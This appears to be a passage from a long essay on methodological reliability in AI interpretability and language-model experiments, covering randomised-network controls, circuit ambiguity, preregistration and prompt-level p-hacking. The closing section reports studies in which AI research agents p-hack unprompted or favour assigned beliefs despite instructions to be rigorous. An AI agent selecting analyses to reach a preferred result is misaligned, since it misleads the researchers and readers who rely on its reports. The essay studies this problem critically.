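The classic example of selected circuits is *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah, Cammarata and others. It presents three circuits from InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model. One detects curves, another recognises dogs' heads facing in either direction, and in the third a car detector seems to spread its signal over several dog neurons. Olah and colleagues studied them in detail, but three chosen circuits cannot show what the rest of the network is like.

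Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, criticised this way of working in his 2023 essay series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He objected that researchers often study simple tasks, pick the examples that work best and judge an explanation by whether it looks convincing. He considered such an explanation a hypothesis, which researchers too often present as a conclusion. He wanted them to show that their tools can solve practical problems, such as finding a flaw deliberately planted in a network.

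Defenders reply that case studies have a different purpose and do not need a random sample, just as biologists could learn from a microscope without randomly sampling cells. One carefully tested circuit is enough to prove that a network can contain a mechanism people understand, which many researchers doubted. It also gives others something to look for in new networks.

This reply works for the claim that some circuits are understandable, but not for claims about most circuits or about how networks work in general. The car circuit shows how easily a field can move from the first kind of claim to the second. Olah and Cammarata took it as an example of superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons makes unrelated concepts share them. Superposition became the leading explanation for neurons with several meanings and a major reason to use sparse autoencoders. Yet Cammarata now says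 this was the only such circuit the team showed and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. He also thinks they misread it, because if the network had stored the car among the dog neurons, later neurons should have read it back out, and he found none that did.

Cammarata now supports a rival theory, so he has a reason to play down the old evidence, although he is also criticising his own work. This circuit is not the only evidence for superposition. But even neurons that clearly have several meanings don't establish superposition, because *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways a neuron could acquire several meanings.

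### The return to single neurons

Researchers still disagree about which unit to study. In 2023 Anthropic said that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. In late 2026 Cammarata and his colleagues at the company Goodfire argued that it was, and so did Shone and Dunlap, who were in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. This change comes partly from newer models and better tools, and partly from how researchers count a neuron's meanings.

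In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as two "poles". He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He adds that these figures depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one job or several depends on whether these count as offshoots.

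Shone and Dunlap give an even clearer example, a neuron in a Llama model that helps to produce the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate the neuron cover two unrelated topics, but it adds the same name to the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by their output, which is defensible because the output is how a neuron affects the rest of the model, but this choice also makes neurons look simpler.

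These differences make it hard to say how much has changed since 2023. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL both times. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from that model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. However, the tools were different, and "one main meaning" may be a looser standard than the 2023 project's.

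Tigges and colleagues concentrate on a neuron's strongest activity, roughly the top and bottom 3% of its values. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one part of a model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This result supports their threshold without relying on how readable the weak activity is. The accuracy of their descriptions is harder to judge. The descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison was with random text. A vague description such as "something about ships" might separate passages about the *Titanic* from random text almost as well as a precise one.

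Another of Cammarata's examples raises the question of asymmetric scrutiny. He found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, then decoded the addresses and found "pr" words there too. This was careful work that corrected a real mistake, but a fair audit would require an equally hard search for hidden second meanings in neurons that seem to have only one.

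Cammarata also says that calling a neuron polysemantic (having several unrelated meanings) is often a claim about the observer. On this view, a better tool or idea may be enough to explain a neuron that nobody can explain now. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless someone says in advance what an arbitrary mixture would look like.

A new explanation of a neuron can be supported by more than the images that suggested it. When Cammarata looked again at the images for a neuron that responded to cats and cars, he saw almost at once that they shared a V shape. He investigated further. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes suppress it. The old explanation gave no reason to expect this. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings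 Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says that he revised the essay two weeks later to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Readers can still disagree about whether the neuron has one meaning or three.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that knowing a neuron's main meaning is enough. A neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when active together with some other neuron, and it will be hard to guarantee that researchers have found all such roles.

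Other tools start by assuming that a neuron has several meanings rather than one. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that breaks down what activates a neuron into small conditions, sorts them into clusters and describes each cluster separately. In one case it separated a neuron's response to causes from its response to prepositions. A system that sorts its evidence into clusters is more likely to find several meanings than one that writes a single description.

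Testing whether findings are useful is a partial check on motivated selection, because it does not require agreement on what counts as one concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This supports the claim that neurons carry usable information, but doesn't show that they are the best unit for interpretability.

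Researchers at Anthropic have not settled on neurons either. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still describes neurons as polysemantic. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts. The team now gives more attention to immediate safety work and to describing models at several levels of abstraction.

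### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A readable explanation would be strong evidence of a learned mechanism if interpretability methods never produced readable explanations for networks without such a mechanism. Researchers can check this by applying their methods to a randomised network, whose weights are scrambled or untrained.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and others, takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some where the signal predicted the emotional situation. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system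 they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation.

The paper's demonstration uses BERT, an early Google language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activity over each sentence. They then looked in every layer for patterns of activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations had p < 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. This is the same problem as with the 20 outcomes, and a correction for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations.

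The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's internal activity. It predicted the sentiment of the reviews better than guessing, even though the network was random. A correction for multiple tests does not solve this problem, because the result may not be due to chance. An untrained network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews. The activity does contain information about sentiment, but that information comes from the words rather than from anything the network computed.

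Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but a statistical test found no significant difference between any layer and the same network in 100 randomised versions. A probe result on the trained BERT could therefore replicate on new reviews and still reveal nothing about what BERT learned.

Another experiment shows how much of a finding can survive randomising a model's layers. Earlier researchers had used probes to argue that language models contain a map of the world. The dead-salmon team trained probes on a small model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. At the input, before any layer had processed the names, the probe already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. When the team randomised the layers but kept the trained input, the figure was still about 38% at the last layer. The trained layers did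 somewhat better than the randomised ones, so they do seem to add to the map. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have wrongly attributed the whole result to the trained layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for other methods. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues showed that the maps can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", even if the method only traced the edges in the photograph. Conneau and colleagues, and later Hewitt and Manning, found that probes can recover linguistic information from randomised networks with high accuracy. Sparse autoencoders also find apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights.

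Methods that intervene on a network can also give misleading results. Some researchers start with a proposed algorithm and look for parts of the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm's steps would. Sutter and colleagues proved that existing methods of this kind can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks.

These results make a readable explanation weaker evidence, though they don't show that explanations of trained networks are false. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of the features from a trained network look interpretable, and 60% of those from a randomised one do. The likelihood ratio for one interpretable feature is then 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, which is almost no evidence that training produced it. Readers can't calculate this ratio if a paper reports only the figure for the trained network.

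The dead-salmon paper exempts exploratory work, so its argument is compatible with the defence of case studies as long as researchers present their cases as hypotheses.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even when a network has learned something, the evidence may fit several accounts of how it works. In a small example from the same paper, a network receives a 0 or a 1, and two neurons, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if either neuron is 1, so it always equals the input. A researcher who switches off B first will find that the output is still correct and can report that A is the circuit, but if she switches off A first, she can report B instead. Both circuits pass the usual test, which is whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour when everything else is off. Preferring the smallest circuit does not settle the choice, because A and B are the same size.

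In this case another experiment settles which account is right. If she forces A to be 1, the full network outputs 1 whatever the input. Someone who thinks that B alone determines the output would wrongly predict that the output still follows the input, so only the account that includes both neurons fits the result. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival accounts.

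Méloux and colleagues measured how common such ambiguity is in networks small enough for an exhaustive search. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations in two ways:

- They listed the possible circuits and ran each one alone. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8, or about 45,500 in total.
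- They started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like their steps under intervention. One algorithm was "either input, but not both", and the other was "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They found 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

Both algorithms compute XOR correctly, but through different steps. A researcher who had tested only one would have found that it matched the network perfectly, and could have announced that this was how the network computed XOR.

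The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches in the algorithm search rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. If anything, the circuit counts are too low, because the search skipped the larger circuits.

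The counts overstate the disagreement, because two circuits can differ by one connection that has almost no effect, and few people would call these rival theories. The finding that two different algorithms both fit perfectly is more serious than the figure of 910,000.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to large language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Real models use each neuron for far more tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations. But when the team trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

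Some researchers would say this ambiguity doesn't matter if two accounts of a circuit both predict what the model will do and help people control it. That is reasonable for someone who wants a working tool, but a paper that claims to have found *the* mechanism also needs evidence against the alternatives.

### Chance, ambiguity and preference

A convincing account of a network can be wrong or arbitrary for three reasons. The method may have produced it by chance, or from structure the network did not learn. The evidence may fit several accounts equally well. Or the researchers may have preferred this account to others with the same support.

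Experiments have documented the first two problems, and both can arise without anyone wanting a particular result. A computer program would find significant patterns in a BERT model with random weights, and it would find 85 perfect circuits for XOR.

Both problems, however, leave more room for researchers' preferences to affect their findings. When thousands of accounts fit the evidence equally well, a researcher has to choose between them on other grounds. She may take the simplest, the first one she found or the one that makes the best story. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its own framework would not prevent researchers from defining a task to favour the explanation they prefer. It recommends that they report how they defined the task.

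The evidence that preference drives these choices is much weaker. Cammarata's account of the car circuit is one researcher's recollection, and it shows that a single example had great influence, but not that the team rejected less attractive ones. The "pr" neuron doesn't show that preference drove the choice either, because nobody has reported what he would have done with a neuron that looked clean.

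An experimenter could measure this selection directly by giving researchers two circuits that fit a behaviour equally well, one with a neat story and one without, and asking them to choose which to write up. To test whether loyalty to a theory affects the choice, the experimenter could first tell some researchers, chosen at random, that their team expects single-meaning neurons, and tell others the opposite. Miao and colleagues did something similar when they assigned political beliefs to AI agents and recorded every analysis the agents tried.

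Interpretability suits such an experiment because AI agents already do some of the selecting. Tigges and colleagues used agents to write descriptions of neurons, and Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to choose neurons for some of their tests. Complete logs of this work would show which candidates the agents examined and which they dropped. But the agents' preferences might differ from those of the people who decide what to publish.

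## Safeguards in interpretability and in experiments on language models

Interpretability researchers can test how well their explanations of a network work on untrained copies with the same design, a safeguard that a school district lacks. But the easy access to networks that makes this possible also lets researchers keep trying until something works, so some have begun to adapt preregistration to their field.

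### Testing against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with randomised networks into a significance test, which works as follows:

1. The researcher fixes a method and a score for the explanations it produces, such as a probe's accuracy or how closely a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour.
2. She applies the method to the trained network and records the score.
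3. She makes B control networks, for example by giving the same architecture random weights.
4. She repeats the whole method on each control and records those scores too.
5. She calculates

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking with its B controls, so its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1). With 20 controls, the smallest possible p is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048. If one control matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is not significant at the 0.05 level. With 100 controls, the smallest possible p is about 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 as long as no more than four controls match the trained network.

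A researcher must repeat her search on the controls, as well as her measurement. If she probes all 12 layers of BERT and reports the best one, she must also take the best of 12 layers from each control. Otherwise she compares the best of 12 trained layers with a typical random one. She could instead test each layer separately with a Bonferroni correction, but p would then have to fall below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, which requires about 240 controls. The controls need no training, and some kinds take no more computation than a single run of the network.

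The test removes findings that an untrained network would have produced just as well. In one experiment, the dead-salmon team trained probes to recognise parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from BERT's internal activity. Only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on 100 randomised versions of BERT, and by much less than a comparison with a simple baseline would suggest. As with the film reviews, much of the information in the other layers comes from the words themselves.

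The result also depends on the choice of control, because different controls test different things. Some keep the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input.

| Control | What it means if the trained network scores higher |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Training made some difference |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | The trained layers add to what the embeddings contain |
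| One block of layers randomised | Training that block made a difference |
| A copy saved partway through training | Later training made a difference |
| The same activity, rotated so that neurons are mixed together | Individual neurons matter, as well as patterns across them |
| The trained network with shuffled labels | The activity is related to the labels |

In the experiment on maps of the world, the controls kept the trained embeddings and still accounted for about 38% of the variation in location. Controls with random embeddings would probably have done worse and made the trained layers look more impressive. The choice of control is therefore another researcher degree of freedom. A researcher who tries several controls and reports the one with the smallest p-value is again selecting results. According to the paper, authors should therefore state which control they used and the reasons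 for their claim.

A small p is evidence that training made a difference, but it does not show that the explanation is correct. Two incompatible circuits could both beat every control, so the paper asks researchers to report all the explanations that fit equally well. The test also does not account for discarded attempts. If the tests are independent, a researcher who tests 20 useless circuits has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, the same as the district with its 20 outcomes.

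### Predictions locked in version control

Preregistration could reveal some of those discarded attempts, but it is rare in AI research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, noted that AI conferences and journals did not require it. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, held small preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021.

Two papers from 2026 illustrate the practice. Both used Git, a version control system that saves changes to files as dated records called commits.

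In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied how small language models learn and lose grammatical rules. One rule was that a sentence beginning "Sue cried because" should continue with "she". A model trained on web text got 94% of such test items right by step 925 of training and almost none by step 3,500, although the text still contained evidence for the rule. Li and Sreedhar wanted to know what determines whether a rule survives, and whether editing the training text could destroy or restore one.

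The researchers fixed their measures, thresholds and predictions before they read the data for each test. For most groups of predictions, they also named a result that would count as a serious failure of the underlying idea. They recorded later changes as dated amendments. Of their 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. Two of the seven results they had named as serious failures occurred.

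The most important failed predictions were about restoring the pronoun rule. All three predictions they could score about destroying the rule came true. They had also predicted that adding evidence back would restore it, but no run showed a valid recovery, even with three times the density of evidence that sustains the rule in another set of texts. They then predicted, in an amendment, that the evidence would restore the rule if the model saw it early enough, and this prediction also failed.

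The paper's subtitle now refers to "asymmetric control", meaning that a rule is easier to destroy than to restore. Without the earlier predictions, Li and Sreedhar could have claimed to have expected this asymmetry all along, and readers could not have detected the HARKing. The record shows that the asymmetry surprised them and that it passed a further test they had expected it to fail.

A rule for discarding results can also hide failures, so the eight unscored predictions need checking. Li and Sreedhar had decided in advance when a result would not count. One such condition was that an edit to the training text also damaged the model's performance on unrelated grammar. This excluded a result that matched their prediction, in which an intermediate dose of contrary evidence destroyed the pronoun rule in all three runs but damaged other rules in two of them.

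Their plan still left some choices open. One prediction was that unrelated abilities would stay "within noise", but they did not define this as a change of at most 0.05 until they scored it. The choice made little difference here, because those abilities all stayed between 0.98 and 1.00.

A training run took about half an hour on one graphics processor, so Li and Sreedhar could easily have rerun a disappointing experiment with a different random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. They did not allow themselves to add seeds after reading a verdict. They also trained 18 networks with reserved seeds and left them unexamined, so that they could later use them once to score two more predictions. These networks serve as held-out data, although they share the others' design and training texts.

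The second paper, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026), examines a common mistake in mathematics, in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. The researchers looked for the layers that write the sign, then tested whether removing a "minus" signal there would change the sign.

They used 1,000 cases from five models to choose the layers and set the pass marks. They then froze six predictions per model in Git before scoring them on 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed and 6 failed. In every model, most of the wrong signs were decided in the last quarter of the layers, but removing the signal there flipped anywhere from 4% to 93% of the wrong minus signs. A random signal of the same size flipped only 1 of 923.

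Phi-4, the model with the most sharply located circuit, was the hardest to change. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted this, so several of their 23 passes are correct predictions that an intervention would fail. Because they had already studied 1,000 cases from the same models, the predictions mainly test whether the patterns repeat on new problems, not whether they hold in other models. Some figures also come from small samples. The 93%, for example, is 13 of 14 errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to nearly 100%.

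The paper explains some of its 6 failures. It attributes those for the model Gemma to the places where the team had agreed to measure, and one for the model Qwen to a reversed sign convention. These explanations may be right, but the team had more reason to look for measurement problems behind the failures than behind the 23 successes. Preregistration did not prevent this uneven scrutiny, but it limited the damage because the paper still counts the failures as failures.

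The two papers' success rates are not comparable measures of quality, because researchers can raise their rate by making safer predictions. Li and Sreedhar were right in 65% of the predictions they could score, and Agarwal and colleagues in 79%.

### Commits, registries and audits

A Git commit protects the content of a plan better than its date. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and history, so nobody can change a committed prediction without changing the identifier. But the person making the commit can set its date to anything, and can rewrite the history before showing it to others. A commit proves that the plan came first only if someone else had a copy of the plan or the identifier before the results existed.

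A public registry independently records when predictions were submitted and can reveal studies that were never published. If a laboratory instead commits its predictions to private repositories, it could make ten sets and release only the repository with the best score.

One advantage of a repository is that it can hold the scoring program, every amendment and the raw results. Li and Sreedhar released their predictions and code so that readers could check the predictions against the code. Researchers could combine the two approaches in minutes by posting a commit's identifier on a public registry before they collect data.

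Neither kind of record helps much if nobody reads it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, start from a case in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues argue that the field needs a standard way to find and resolve such conflicts, and make three proposals:

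- a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms, negative results and partial results at any time, including results too small for a paper
- guidelines that the community revises as it learns which checks work
- a system that traces each claim back to the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on

The sample guidelines from Lan and colleagues address several ways of selecting results. An auditor would ask for results on random or complete samples, including the failures, to guard against hand-picked examples. The auditor would also ask whether the researchers had run their method on random networks or scrambled labels, to check whether it produces explanations even when there is nothing to explain. Lan and colleagues warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist that certifies a study as correct.

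Such a platform would record failed replications that now get lost in chat servers and private messages. It could not recover attempts that the original researchers kept to themselves. It would also depend on volunteers, who might audit only the claims they dislike. Lan and colleagues have only proposed the platform, so there is no evidence yet of how well it would work.

### Experiments that cost cents

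The temptation to keep trying is especially strong when language models replace human participants. Researchers now give models the economic games, moral dilemmas and reasoning tasks that psychologists give people. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that such experiments leave many choices open and that each attempt costs very little. To try another version of an experiment, a psychologist has to recruit and pay more people, while a researcher using a language model can change a few words and have new results within seconds, for a few cents.

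Vaccaro demonstrated the problem with anchoring, the tendency for a number that people have just seen to pull their next estimate towards it. The experiment varied six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | 9 |
| Instructions given to the model | 3 |
| Distance of the anchor | 3 |
| Way of presenting the anchor | 3 |
| Question | 5 |
| Keep or drop outliers | 2 |

This makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions. Vaccaro measured each on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. By choosing which version to run, a researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the opposite effect.

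She could even make a selected result look robust by reporting that three different models all show the effect. There are 84 ways to choose three models from nine, and 270 combinations of the other choices for each, but readers may take the report as three confirmations.

Some of this variation is not arbitrary, because all of the choices except the rule for outliers change the experiment itself, not just the analysis. A model may really be more prone to anchoring on one question than on another, so two different results can both be correct. The 2,430 results show how much room researchers have to select a result, and Vaccaro makes no claim about whether language models are prone to anchoring in general.

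Vaccaro's template for preregistering these experiments includes details that an ordinary form would miss. The researcher must give:

- the exact version of each model, its settings and its limits on time and length
- the full text of every prompt
- how many prompts and models she tried beforehand, and whether the results influenced her hypothesis
- what she will do with refusals and answers she cannot interpret
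- every variation she plans to use as a check on robustness, all of which she must later report

In 2023, Horton and colleagues argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They think it suits expensive studies, because the cost of rerunning them already discourages researchers from searching for a better result. Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because nothing else then discourages the search. Researchers who combine published studies can also try another analysis at almost no cost, and preregistration has become widely accepted in their field.

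Low cost also helps readers. Anyone who doubts a result can rerun the experiment with other prompts and models, which would be impossible for most trials in schools. But few reviewers have the time. Rerunning the researchers' code is easier, but it repeats only the version they chose to publish. Where a full set of variations costs a few dollars, the best answer to Horton and colleagues may be to preregister the whole set and report every result.

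Experiments on language models are easy to rerun, which causes a further problem that neither side of this exchange fully solves. When the district preregisters a second trial of its app, it tests new pupils, so the results could contradict the first trial. But a researcher can rerun an experiment on the same language model, which with the right settings gives nearly the same answers. She can search privately for a prompt that works, preregister it, and then "confirm" the result on that model. Vaccaro's template calls for the researcher to disclose the search, but she could lie about how many versions she tried, or forget.

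### Registering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose testing on a model that the researcher could not have tuned her prompt to. She develops her procedure on existing models, preregisters it with a rule for which future models count, and then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

To see whether this works, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by people or by AI. The reviews predate widely available language models, so the share written by AI should be zero. In the second, models read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing happened between the two days to change what people ate, so the second day should have fewer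 calories in about half of the pairs.

They tried 11 configurations, which varied the wording of the prompt, the amount of randomness in the answers and whether the model saw one item or ten at a time. They counted a configuration as a successful p-hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. They then checked whether each successful configuration also succeeded on the next model released.

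| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful p-hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Carried over to the next model | 6 (26.1%) | 12 (27.3%) |
| Success rate across all valid results | 12% | 24% |

These figures cover 20 models from four companies, most of them already released when the study began. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by preregistering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%.

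The last row of the table, which is based on a count of all the published results, helps explain why so many p-hacks failed. In the food diaries, a configuration that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, compared with 24% for all configurations. Success on one model barely predicted success on the next, so testing on another model was much like testing on a fresh sample of pupils.

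Most of the p-hacks were probably weak to begin with, because the threshold was only 53%. A model that guessed at random would reach it in about 31% of experiments with 100 pairs. Thomas and colleagues explain that a significant result would require 59%, which only two results reached. They chose the lower threshold deliberately, to detect small shifts. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about a determined researcher who has found a prompt with a strong effect.

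Results carried over more systematically in the peer reviews, where a configuration that had worked before was about twice as likely as average to work again. Four of the six configurations that carried over showed the model ten reviews at once. This produced false positives in Gemini 3 Flash, then in Claude Opus 4.6, and then in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labelled up to 13% of the reviews as AI. The other two used prompts that nudged the model towards finding AI text. If many models share a weakness, waiting for the next model offers little protection, just as a replication cannot expose a flaw it shares with the original study.

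The method worked fairly well even against a researcher who tried to get around it. If she registered the configuration with the strongest result so far, or the one that had worked most often, at least 60% of the p-hacks still failed. When she could use models from only one company, at least 50% failed, although some of these samples were very small. The method also did not seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really had fewer calories more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as the original model did on a new sample.

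She could also register several configurations and report only the one that works. If each had a 27% chance of carrying over and the chances were independent, four registrations would give her a 72% chance of at least one success. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted, a popular registration site, blocks near-duplicates, and the OSF eventually makes registrations public. But readers still have to look for the registrations she didn't report.

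Waiting for a better model without preregistering would not have the same benefit. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be p-hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations, which a researcher free to search could have found. Preregistration prevents that search and adds little delay, because the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

The method suits claims about language models in general and studies that use a model as a measuring tool, but not claims about a particular circuit, because the next model will have different neurons. To test a claim about a circuit, a researcher could hold back new prompts, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their new problems. If she claims that training a small network reliably produces a certain mechanism, she could also train new copies, like the reserved networks of Li and Sreedhar.

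### AI agents that do the research

Researchers increasingly let AI agents choose and run analyses as well. Thomas and colleagues cite studies by Luo and colleagues (2025) and Asher and colleagues (2026) as evidence that such systems often p-hack without being told to. How often this happens probably depends on the model, the task and the instructions. The agents Miao and colleagues studied tended to favour their assigned beliefs despite instructions to be rigorous.

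Thomas and colleagues suggest building their method into these systems, so that an agent must register its procedure before the model for the final test exists. Agents also have an advantage over people, because a full log of an agent's work would let readers count the attempts and correct for them. But the people who run the agents decide whether to publish the log, and they may start several agents and keep only the one with the best result.
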